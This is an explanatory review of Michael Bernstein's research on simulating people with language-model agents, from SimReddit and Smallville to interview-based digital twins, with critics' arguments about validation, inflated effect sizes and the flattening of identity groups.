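# Michael Bernstein's case for simulating people with language models, and its critics

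## What Bernstein claims, and the simulated communities it began with

Michael Bernstein is a professor of computer science at Stanford University who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems and how those systems change their behavior. He designs online social spaces and tools for building them. He took leave from Stanford until autumn 2026 as a co-founder of Simile, a company that surveys simulated consumers. Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina (2026), *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*.

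Since 2022, Bernstein and a changing group of co-authors, most often led by his former doctoral student Joon Sung Park, have built generative agents, which are software characters that imitate people. A large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, generates each agent's words and choices from a description or record of a person. In social simulation, which predates LLMs, a researcher programs many simulated individuals, lets them interact and watches what pattern appears in the group. LLM social simulation treats an LLM's output as if it were data collected from human research subjects.

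### Why the older simulations fell short

The best-known early simulation is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. As Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) describes it, dots on a grid like a chessboard stand for households. They act only on a slight preference for neighbours of their own race, which is enough to produce a segregated town. Video game developers long built characters in a similar way, by writing out what each character does in each situation. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O’Brien and colleagues, including Bernstein, argue that nobody can write enough rules by hand to cover an open world, and that such characters cannot do anything missing from their script. Programs that learn by trial and reward removed the need for hand-written rules, but they did well mainly in competitive games with a clear score,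 which ordinary social life lacks.

Bernstein draws the same lesson for social science. In his research statement, he calls existing simulations "too brittle" for the contingencies of human behaviour. *A "more human" AI* (Tiwari, 2024) reports a talk at Johns Hopkins University in which he said more bluntly that behaviour "depends on things", while "today's models are rigid". He thinks this rigidity partly explains why behavioural simulation has been slowly declining as a method for a quarter of a century. LLMs make the method worth reconsidering because their training text already contains people flirting, quarrelling, planning and complaining in all sorts of circumstances, so nobody has to write a rule for each.

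Bernstein argues that every design contains a guess about behaviour. His *Research Statement* gives two examples: a social network adds a feature on the assumption that it will slow the spread of misinformation, and a policymaker passes a law on the assumption that it will increase small-business investment. Usually nobody checks the assumption until the change has taken effect. A simulation would let the designer or policymaker ask "what if?" beforehand, notice unexpected consequences and try again. At Johns Hopkins he added that user studies leave out second- and third-order effects, which arise when people respond to one another's responses.

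This argument shows that LLMs are more flexible than rules, but not that their responses are right. When a rule-based character meets an unforeseen situation, it stops or does something silly, so everyone can see the model's limits. An LLM will respond fluently to nearly any situation, even when it has no good basis for its response.

### A forum full of invented members

*Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, including Bernstein, 2022) introduced the first system in this line, with fairly modest claims. It addressed a familiar problem for founders of online communities, which is how to test a design before many people join. A founder can ask a dozen friends to try it, but friends are polite to each other, and trolls arrive only as the community grows. Large platforms can test a change on some of their existing users, but this exposes real people to an untried design, and a new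 community has no existing users.

Their tool, SimReddit, imitates a page of Reddit, a site that hosts more than 100,000 topic forums known as subreddits. The designer types in the forum's goal, its rules and about ten sample members, each with a name and a short description such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, then does the rest in three stages:

1. It extends the ten sample members to a thousand new ones on the same themes.
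2. It writes opening posts. For each, the tool assembles a prompt from one member's description, the forum's goal and its rules, and GPT-3 completes it.
3. It writes replies. The tool draws a probability for each thread, centred on 0.65, and flips a coin with that weighting to decide whether another reply follows, up to a limit of about eight. At each turn there is an even chance that the tool brings in a new member.

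The rules nudge what simulated members write. For a member described as a bully and a troll, the system generated an insult aimed at impressionist painters and whoever had praised them. After the designer added "be kind", the same member expressed mild dislike. The WhatIf function inserts a troll or a moderator at a chosen point in a conversation and generates what follows. The Multiverse function reruns a conversation or the whole forum with more randomness to show the designer several ways the same design could turn out.

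The simulated communities include nasty posts on purpose. GPT-3 learned from a web with plenty of abuse in it, which is a defect in most products but useful here.

To test whether the conversations were plausible, the team chose 50 subreddits created after GPT-3's release, so that the model could not repeat them from memory, and regenerated each from its goal and rules. They then showed 200 participants pairs of conversations, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was real. Each of four groups of 50 participants saw synthetic conversations from a different source. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Participants were wrong 41% of the time when the synthetic conversations came from SimReddit, and 32% of the time when paid online workers had written them to the same brief. The error rate fell to 21% when the team withheld the forum's goal and rules from the prompt, and was about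 a third when they left out the member descriptions.

Park and colleagues call 41% nearly chance, which is a little generous. With 50 judges and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average is uncertain by only about three points either way, so the judges as a group did better than chance. The comparison with human writers is also less impressive than it sounds, because the workers spent only around ten minutes each. Still, the model's imitation of a community fooled people more often than a human imitation did, and the forums it imitated were not in its training data.

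The second study tested whether SimReddit helps people design communities. Sixteen people who had designed or moderated online spaces each drafted a subreddit, read the posts SimReddit generated for it, revised the draft and read the new posts. Thirteen had found it daunting to imagine how a new community might succeed or fail. Fifteen changed their designs. One, planning a forum for events around Pittsburgh, had expected listings but found generated members looking for company to go sightseeing, and thought this a good use of the forum. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, read a generated post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that a rule against misinformation would not keep out organised trolling. All sixteen said the tool added something to how they thought about design, though fifteen also noticed posts that a real person was unlikely to write.

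This is decent evidence that the output gets designers thinking, but weaker evidence that their designs got better. The study had no comparison group that revised drafts with, say, a checklist of common problems. It also ended with the interviews, so it could not show whether the new rules worked on real members.

Park and colleagues write that social simulacra will not predict the future, however good the underlying model becomes, and that they "cannot and should not replace actual participatory engagement with users". They also describe two ways the tool could mislead designers. A designer who has seen a long list of problems may conclude that there are no others. Because abuse often drives women and minorities out of online spaces, a model trained on those spaces may also leave them out, and the designer may then overlook their needs.

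### Smallville

SimReddit's members have no past. Each post comes from a one-line description and the thread so far, so nobody in the forum can hold a grudge or keep an appointment. The 2023 *Generative Agents* paper added memory and a place to live: Smallville, a cartoon village in the style of the game The Sims, with 25 inhabitants, running on the version of ChatGPT then available. Each inhabitant begins as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for instance, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and thinks well of the old couple next door. (The paper notes that verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand, and that the agents have no more real agency than an animated Disney character.)

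Whatever an agent observes goes into its memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences like "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon outgrows what the LLM can take in at once, so the system has to select. It gives every memory a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

In Smallville, all three weights (the αs) equal 1, and the system rescales each ingredient to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

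- Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. After a full day it stands at about 89% of where it started.
- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the LLM itself assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The LLM converts both texts into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the system computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for texts with related meanings.

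The top-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt, and the LLM produces the agent's next words or action from them.

Retrieval alone left the agents rather shallow. When the researchers asked the student Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named the dormitory neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. So the system adds reflection. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the LLM reads the agent's latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and writes general conclusions, citing the memories that support them. These conclusions go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

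The agents also need plans, because an LLM that considers only the present moment will send Klaus to lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. The LLM therefore sketches the day in five to eight blocks, splits those into hours, and splits the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The system stores this plan in memory too. At each step, the LLM checks whether something the agent has just noticed should change the plan.

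To test the design, the team "interviewed" agents after two days of game time, asking about their identity, memories and plans, how they would react to an emergency, and what they thought of other people. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by believability, or how humanlike the behaviour seemed. One set came from the full system, three from versions with parts switched off, and the fifth from online workers who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers used TrueSkill, a method for ranking video-game players, to convert the rankings into ratings, with higher ratings meaning more believable answers.

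| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human workers in character | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the human workers and the most stripped-down version. The ordering is good evidence that each component contributes. The win over the human workers calls for more caution because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, they wanted a basic standard of competence and did not recruit skilled actors or authors. A more basic limit is that John Lin doesn't exist, so evaluators could judge whether an answer suited his file but couldn't check it against a real pharmacist's answers.

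Smallville became famous for a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding the party at the café, gave Maria a crush on Klaus, and scripted nothing else. Over two days of game time, the number of agents who knew about the party rose from 1 to 13, and the team traced each agent's knowledge to a conversation in its memory. Isabella decorated the café, Maria helped and asked Klaus to come, and five of the twelve invited agents attended. Of the seven who didn't, three cited conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The number of agents who knew about another agent's run for mayor rose from 1 to 8.

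The result is charming, and people do behave like that. But the paper describes a single run of two simulated days, which took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars, and it does not compare the invitation's spread with how fast one spreads in a real village.

The agents' errors are at least as informative. Agents walked into shops after closing time and into a one-person bathroom that was already occupied. Some started going to the bar for lunch after they discovered it. They also embellished what they knew, and one said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. The agents were also much too nice. Isabella hardly ever refused a suggestion, whether for a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and after a while she professed an interest in English literature that was not in her description. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is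 instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite. SimReddit, which readily produced trolls, ran on the original GPT-3, which had not gone through that training. For anyone who wants to simulate conflict, the choice of model could matter as much as the memory system.

The paper's ethics section says the agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in research or design. It recommends them for early prototyping, when participants are hard to gather, and for testing theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people. The second use is in tension with the warning, because if nobody can safely test a theory on people, nobody can check the simulation's answer. Tiwari reports that Bernstein repeated the general advice at Johns Hopkins, telling the audience to engage with "stakeholders and users and communities" and to use the models for questions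 they could not otherwise have asked.

### Believable or accurate

Both early systems passed tests of whether their output looked convincing to observers. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam think relying on such tests is the field's central weakness. Their 2025 review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, covered 35 papers that simulate interacting people with LLMs, including *Social Simulacra* and *Generative Agents*. Fifteen relied on subjective validation alone, such as a judge's impression or a loose resemblance to a known social pattern. In 22, the primary validation was entirely subjective. A few papers had an LLM assess how humanlike the LLM's output was.

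Larooij and Törnberg also give a different history of the subject from Bernstein's. Social scientists complained that the simulated people in older agent-based models were too simple, which is the complaint Bernstein answers. But they also complained that modellers could seldom show any connection between the model and the real world, and that a model with so many adjustable assumptions could fit almost any data. LLMs don't help with this second problem, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that they probably make it worse. Anyone could see why the dots in Schelling's crude model separated, but nobody can trace why an LLM gave a particular output. The same prompt can also give different outputs, and runs are so expensive that most studies do only one.

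The standard they want is operational validity, a term from the older modelling literature meaning that a model's behaviour is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They give the example of social-media simulations, whose usual purpose is to test how a change of algorithm affects users. Simulated users must therefore react to each other, and to the algorithm, when and how real users would. Researchers tend to check instead whether the generated posts read like real posts.

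If applied consistently, this standard gives different results for the two Stanford systems. SimReddit's stated purpose was to get designers to think of things they had missed, and the study of sixteen designers tested that directly, though without a comparison group. For that purpose, the trolls in *Social Simulacra* don't need to appear at the true rate. Smallville is harder to defend if someone proposes using it to test social theories or policies, because its believability ratings don't measure whether a real town would do the same. Larooij and Törnberg say relevant evidence would come from comparing each agent with the particular person it is supposed to represent, using surveys or experiments that the person has also taken.

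They made the point again that November in the journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) still finds no consensus on how to validate these systems and warns of their early use in high-stakes areas.

Bernstein had raised the question himself. In his research statement, he lists the successes of generative agents, then asks "how accurate are these simulations, under what conditions", and what scientific method would allow rigorous tests of theory with them. He and his critics agree that these questions are still open, but disagree about how likely anyone is to answer them.

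### From prototype to research method

The aim of the work has changed a good deal since 2022, when the work was meant as a prototyping aid and *Social Simulacra* stated that perfect resemblance to reality was not the goal.

In 2023 Bernstein emphasised believability. The abstract of his October keynote, *Generative Agents*, opens with "believable proxies" of human attitudes and behaviour, and lists social policy interventions among their uses, alongside immersive games. He therefore hoped to inform policy before anyone had tested the simulations' accuracy.

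By 2024 he had changed the opening from "believable proxies" to "effective models". The new wording is in the abstract for a workshop talk, *Interactive Simulacra of Human Attitudes and Behavior*, which otherwise follows the keynote closely. The abstract also replaces Smallville with a study in which agents modelled on 1,000 Americans reproduced their attitudes and behaviour 85% as well as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. Stanford HAI's article on that study, *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, describes the same change in a heading, "From Believability to Accuracy".

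In 2025 Bernstein, Jacy Anthis and others argued for simulation as a research method in a position paper, and the Stanford team did so in a policy brief. In the brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers that agents could help estimate average answers to a national survey or the effects that a survey experiment would find. They also ask policymakers to be wary of analyses that overclaim, and they leave two questions open: how accurate the agents are about behaviour as opposed to attitudes, and what it would take for them to estimate the impact of a policy change. Both questions apply to the law meant to encourage small-business investment, one of Bernstein's own examples of an untested assumption.

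## Tests against real individuals and real experiments

By November 2024, Bernstein's group had built agents based on real people, so it could compare each agent with the person it represented. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans, built an agent of each one from the transcript, and gave the people and their agents the same surveys and experiments. An April 2026 revision gave the paper this title and changed some of the results.

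### From an interview to an agent

A recruitment firm supplied participants who roughly matched American adults in age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each earned $60 for the first session and $30 for repeating the surveys and experiments two weeks later. An LLM with a synthetic voice conducted the interviews. It asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the story of the participant's life, and added its own follow-ups, 82 on average, when an answer seemed incomplete. The interviews lasted about two hours, and the typical participant spoke about 6,500 words. The team took the script, slightly shortened, from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so that they could not tailor the questions to the tests.

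The agents are simpler than Smallville's. The system puts the whole transcript into the prompt instead of retrieving a few memories. It adds notes about the participant that GPT-4o, the LLM behind the agents, wrote beforehand in the role of a psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist or demographer, depending on the question. The prompt then instructs GPT-4o to describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, give reasons why this participant might choose it, and predict the participant's choice, which is closer to forecasting than to acting. The study tests the agents one at a time, so it cannot show whether a town of them would behave like a real town.

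### What the 85% measures

The main test was the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the 2024 version, the agents picked the same answer as their human counterparts on 68.85% of 177 multiple-choice questions. People are not perfectly consistent either, and when the participants took the survey again after two weeks, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Normalized accuracy divides the first figure by the second:

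68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Random guessing would match 27% of the answers. The team also tried demographic prompting, which gives the LLM only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology. It scored 0.71.

About 69% of the agents' answers matched those of the people they simulated, though Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* reported that the answers were "85 percent identical". Out of 177 questions, the average agent matched its person's answers on about 122, and the average person repeated their own answers on about 144. An agent given only four basic demographic facts matched roughly 102, so the two-hour interview added about 20 matching answers per person.

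*Position*, the 2025 paper that Bernstein wrote with Jacy Anthis and others, cautions that the right baseline for the 85% is unclear. Chance is a very low bar because most people give the same answer to many survey questions. A program that always chose the most popular answer would do better than 27% without any information about individual respondents.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose a woman would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Someone who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.10. Dividing by self-consistency is still a sensible correction for noisy answers, but a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the agents are 85% as accurate as the best possible predictor.

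Bernstein told Scientific American that a two-hour interview does not capture a person "in anything near your entirety" but does seem enough "to gather a sense of your attitudes". The magazine's reporter had an agent made and found much the same. It expressed a view of God close to the reporter's own and correctly guessed that the family had kept dogs. But when asked for an embarrassing memory, it made up a college party at which the reporter fell onto a table of snacks.

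### Personality and behaviour

The agents also took a test of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and played five games for money, such as one in which the player decides how much of $5 to give a stranger. For these, Park and colleagues report a normalized correlation, which is the correlation between the agents' scores and the people's, divided by the correlation between the people's scores and their own later scores. It was 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for the games. The 0.85 is a different measure, so comparing it with these numbers doesn't show exactly how much worse the agents did.

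The figure for the games is also unreliable. The team calculates a separate correlation for each person from only five games, and the results vary enormously between people. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the amounts match, so an agent that gives too much in every game can still score perfectly if its giving rises and falls with the person's. The mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual choices, does measure this, and the interviews did not significantly reduce it in the games.

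Bernstein's 2024 abstract therefore went too far in applying the 85% to behaviour as well as attitudes. The figure comes from the GSS, which records what people say about themselves. The games are the study's only test of choices with money at stake, and it is uncertain whether the interview helped at all there. The 2025 policy brief fits the results better because it treats accuracy about behaviour as an open question.

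### What the 2026 revision changed

The 2024 version had also claimed that interviews were a better basis for agents than surveys. Agents made from participants' answers to structured questions scored only 0.76 on the GSS. In the revision, interviews have almost no advantage over surveys.

| What the agent knows | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.82 |
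| Interview and survey answers | – | 0.86 |
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The model is still GPT-4o, but the test now leaves out 27 GSS questions that the interviewer had more or less already asked, such as whether the participant was born in the United States. Park and colleagues found them by checking 54,694 pairings of GSS and interview questions, and 150 GSS questions remain. With the 27 put back, the interview agents score about 0.02 higher, so the removal explains their fall from 0.85 to 0.83. The agents' lead over demographic prompting also shrank from 14 points to 9, so some of the 2024 lead came from questions the participants had already answered in their interviews.

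The rise in the survey agents' score has more to do with which of a person's answers they are allowed to see. For its main result, the revision hides only the question under test. An agent predicting someone's view of sex before marriage can therefore read that person's view of sex among 14- to 16-year-olds. The team also hid the whole block of related questions for a sample of 100 agents. The survey agents then scored 0.77, close to the 2024 figure, while the interview agents in the same sample scored 0.82.

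So the original claim holds only if the survey covers different topics from the researcher's question. Since the core GSS takes about half an hour, a survey will often be the better choice. The interview agents still had clearly higher correlations than the survey agents on personality (0.80 against 0.65) and the games (0.66 against 0.38), although the survey agents had a smaller average error on personality. Compared with demographic prompting, both kinds of agent narrowed most of the accuracy gaps between political and racial groups.

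A longer interview or a better model doesn't seem to help much. Agents still scored 0.79 on the GSS with a random 80% of the transcript deleted. In a trial with 50 agents, GPT-5 matched 67% of people's answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. A transcript may not contain much more about a person's survey answers than GPT-4o already gets out of it. The agents also do more than look up answers in the transcript. When the team dropped the 100 questions that the transcripts most often answered directly, the interview agents' score fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

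### Other people and other questions

Bernstein also co-wrote a study of retirement saving, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), with four researchers at the insurer AXA. It is no more independent than the first study, but it uses different people, questions and software. The team took respondents over 50 in France, Germany and Spain from a large European survey and gave an LLM about 175 of each person's answers. Because the survey's privacy rules did not allow the leading commercial models, they used Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small model that runs on local machines. The choice of model may account for some of the errors.

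As in the American study, agents with survey answers did better than agents with only demographics. Across 15 questions, the team measured how far the spread of simulated answers was from the real one, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The average distance fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Predictions about particular people were much less impressive. When the survey asked people how likely they were to be working full-time after 63, the survey agents' predictions correlated with the real answers at only 0.28. That beats 0.08 for demographics, but an ordinary statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the same question reached 0.44. (The comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher with a new question has no such answers to train on.)

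Both kinds of agent avoided extreme answers, and both calculated interest correctly more often than people did. The survey asked what €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest, and nearly every demographic agent gave the right answer, €2,420. That would be a serious fault for a pension provider that wanted to know how many of its customers misunderstand interest.

Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier American finding that risk tolerance, financial knowledge and a habit of thinking about the future are each linked to higher savings, and that their effects depend on one another. Demographic agents reproduced the separate effects, but only the survey agents produced interactions, some of which had the wrong size or direction.

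Results from outside the group have been more discouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study finding that "digital twins", agents modelled on particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with humans in preregistered tests and lists five systematic distortions. LLMs got only 30–40% of answers right on SocioBench, a benchmark cited by Garzón and colleagues that draws on more than 480,000 survey records from over 30 countries.

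These tests differ too much from the Stanford study for their scores to be compared directly. But they bear on a weakness in the evidence. *Position* concedes that researchers have mostly tested simulations on the best-known questionnaires and the best-studied populations. The GSS and American adults are prime examples, so the 85% may well be near the favourable end of what to expect.

### Five experiments

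A policymaker usually cares less about any one person than about a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to the average outcome. Errors about individuals might cancel out in an average if they aren't all in the same direction.

Park and colleagues tested this with five published experiments, chosen because an LLM could read the materials and because about 1,000 people should be enough to detect the effect. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medicines, either by accident or on purpose, and then chose whether to spend time assigning blame. The 1,052 participants and their agents completed all five experiments. The table gives the effects in the revised version as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

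| Experiment | People | Interview agents | Demographic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for deliberate harm | 8.03 | 12.59 | 13.43 |
| Fair procedures and disappointment | 0.40 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Stepping into friends' conflicts | 0.93 | 2.98 | 4.22 |
| Harming a dehumanized stranger | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Power and trust | 0.36 | 2.97 | 5.52 |

People showed a statistically significant effect in four of the five experiments, all but the one about the dehumanized stranger. The interview agents showed significant effects in the same four, while the demographic agents showed them in all five. Across the five experiments, the interview agents' effect sizes correlated with the human effect sizes at 0.98.

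That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. The blame experiment has an effect more than eight times as large as any other, so a simulation that gets this one roughly right will have a correlation close to 1 almost regardless of how it does on the others. Demographic prompting, for example, reached 0.93. Without the blame experiment, the interview agents' correlation falls to about 0.75 and the demographic agents' to about 0.57. These two figures were calculated for this report from the published effect sizes. Four experiments are too few to make either figure reliable, and Park and colleagues say that even five are too few to compare effect sizes properly. The results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since the original experiments were published between 2015 and 2017.

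The simulated effect sizes are far too large. The effect of power on trust is about eight times what it is in people, and the effect of fairness is more than three times. The 2024 version had the same problem, with effects of 0.33 and 0.40 in people becoming 2.97 and 1.48 in the simulation. The use of Cohen's d may partly explain this. It divides the difference in averages by the standard deviation, so agents that vary less than people will show a larger d even when the difference in averages is right.

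Exaggeration on this scale matters for pilot testing, one of the uses Park and colleagues recommend. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used the simulated effect to plan the trust experiment would recruit about a seventieth of the people required.

### Seventy experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a far larger test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Bernstein was not involved, though the sociologist Robb Willer worked on both this study and the one with 1,052 people. The team collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of invented respondents along with each experiment's materials, asked how such people would respond, and compared average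 answers between conditions.

The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain it. The real effects are estimates, and their sampling error lowers the correlation. Adjusting for that error raised it to 0.91.

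*Position* mistakenly cites this result as GPT-4 predicting "91% of the variation" in treatment effects. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83%, and the unadjusted 0.85 to about 72%. Both figures are still remarkable for a model that had no interviews to draw on. Together with the demographic agents' performance in the five experiments, they suggest that predicting an average effect requires little knowledge of individuals, and that long interviews are worthwhile mainly when the aim is to predict particular people.

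The economist Steve Bickley, discussing the version of the study that later appeared in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4 overestimated the effects here too, by about a factor of two. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because it stays the same when every prediction is doubled. GPT-4 could therefore help a health agency choose the best of ten vaccination messages, but not decide whether that message is worth paying for. Bickley also notes that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone.

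Training on real experiments may reduce such errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, including Bernstein and Park, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not used in training, their best model came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. This is promising, although matching that distribution more closely does not guarantee a better estimate of a treatment's effect.

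Hewitt and colleagues had weaker results for field experiments, which measure what people do in their ordinary lives, and for differences in a treatment's effect between subgroups. A government would most want these two kinds of results before passing Bernstein's hypothetical law on small-business investment, since it would need to know whether owners would invest, and which ones.

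## Whether simulated groups resemble real ones

A government that wants to know which business owners would invest needs simulated groups that differ from each other about as much as real groups do. It also needs variety within each group, because owners of the same age and politics don't all make the same decision. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that demographic prompting misrepresents groups. They attribute two faults to how developers train LLMs and a third to the prompt itself.

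### What a demographic label calls up

LLMs learn from web text that seldom records who wrote it. A blind woman posting about border policy has little reason to mention that she is blind, and a sighted writer may well have written the posts that do mention a "blind person". An LLM prompted to answer as a person with impaired vision therefore draws on what others say about the group at least as readily as on what its members say. Wang and colleagues call this "misportrayal", meaning that the simulated member resembles an outsider's idea of one. When they asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, the answer focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

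Flattening means that the simulated members of a group vary less than the real ones. Training adjusts a model to give higher probability to the words that actually came next in its training text. Wang and colleagues argue that this favours likely answers over varied ones, so differences within a group get lost. For example, a model answering as a woman may miss how Black women's experiences differ from White women's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) makes much the same argument and calls the result an "average persona".

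The remaining objection is that a demographic prompt essentializes identity by treating it as a fixed set of traits that explains what a person says. For example, GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when told to answer as a Black woman, and some with "Hey buddy" when told to answer as a White man.

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans covering 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, and disability. They asked members of each group to answer questions as themselves, and outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. They then prompted four LLMs from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) to answer as a person with each identity, and collected 100 answers per question.

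All nine questions were open-ended. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, two asked about politics, and three were annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive. The last three sought a wide range of reactions to topics such as an app for renting other people's personalities. The team used six measures of how close each LLM's answers were to each set of human answers, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and position on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity and question.

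On the question about lived experience, the LLMs were significantly closer to outsiders than to members in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, they were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The annotation tasks showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

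All six measures judge the same answers, so these counts are less independent than they look. But the results for non-binary people and people with impaired vision held across all four models and both kinds of question, so a quirk of measurement is unlikely to explain them. Wang and colleagues suspect that misportrayal is worst for groups whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. White people, for instance, seldom mention that they are White.

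Flattening was far more general. All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. This comparison is a bit uneven because participants placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the trouble of having their pronouns ignored. One participant described using both he/him and they/them, a complication missing from the models' answers.

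Wang and colleagues also tried replacing identity labels with names, because a name such as Darnell Pierre appears beside its owner's writing more often than the label "Black man" does. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members of these groups, though not all the way, and it helped less for White people. A name also cannot show that someone is blind or non-binary. Raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of words, did not restore human variety either. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's words were as varied as people's only because it was producing gibberish, and its answers still varied less in meaning.

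Researchers don't need demographic labels if they only want a wide range of reactions, which is roughly what SimReddit was for. Invented personas with details such as a cat named George produced the most varied answers in three of the four models, and star signs or personality types did well in the fourth. One measure overstated how varied the personas' answers were, because the models often repeated the invented details.

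### How accuracy can hide flattening

Choosing the agent that predicts individuals most accurately can make a simulated group less like the real one. If 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, an agent that always says yes will be right about 60% of the members while leaving out the minority's answer. An agent that says yes at random 60% of the time will reproduce the group's split on average, but it will be right about only 52% of the members (0.6² + 0.4²).

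The same numbers expose a gap in Wang and colleagues' explanation of flattening. LLM training does not reward the model for being right most often. It penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the model gives yes a probability of q, its average penalty is:

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is exactly 0.6. If a model learned this perfectly and a researcher sampled answers according to its probabilities, the answers would reproduce the split. So flattening must have another cause, such as imperfect learning or later changes developers make to the model.

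Wang and colleagues say their claim does not cover models whose initial training uses human feedback, or models trained on a new dataset that links each text to its author's identity. They also suspect that alignment made the two GPT models' responses especially flat. But all four of their models had further training as chatbots, including the "uncensored" one, whose makers had removed moralizing answers from the training data. The experiment therefore shows that these chatbots flatten groups, but not which stage of training is responsible.

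### Whether newer models have the same problem

The clearest evidence on the cause comes from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which compares base models with post-trained ones. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. The team had both versions of three open models answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, and also with no group specified.

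In every comparison, the base version's answers were closer to the real distribution than the post-trained version's. For the largest model, about 27% of the base version's answers would have had to change to match it, compared with 43% of the post-trained version's. The post-trained versions also repeated themselves far more, and using a temperature of 1.5 did not fix this.

Post-training also exaggerated the differences between groups, which were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about double their real size in the post-trained ones. A post-trained model therefore tends to produce Republicans who are too similar to each other and too different from Democrats. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding, but suggests that much of the problem comes from post-training rather than text prediction. It also fits Park and colleagues' suspicion that instruction tuning, which is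 part of post-training, made Smallville's inhabitants so agreeable.

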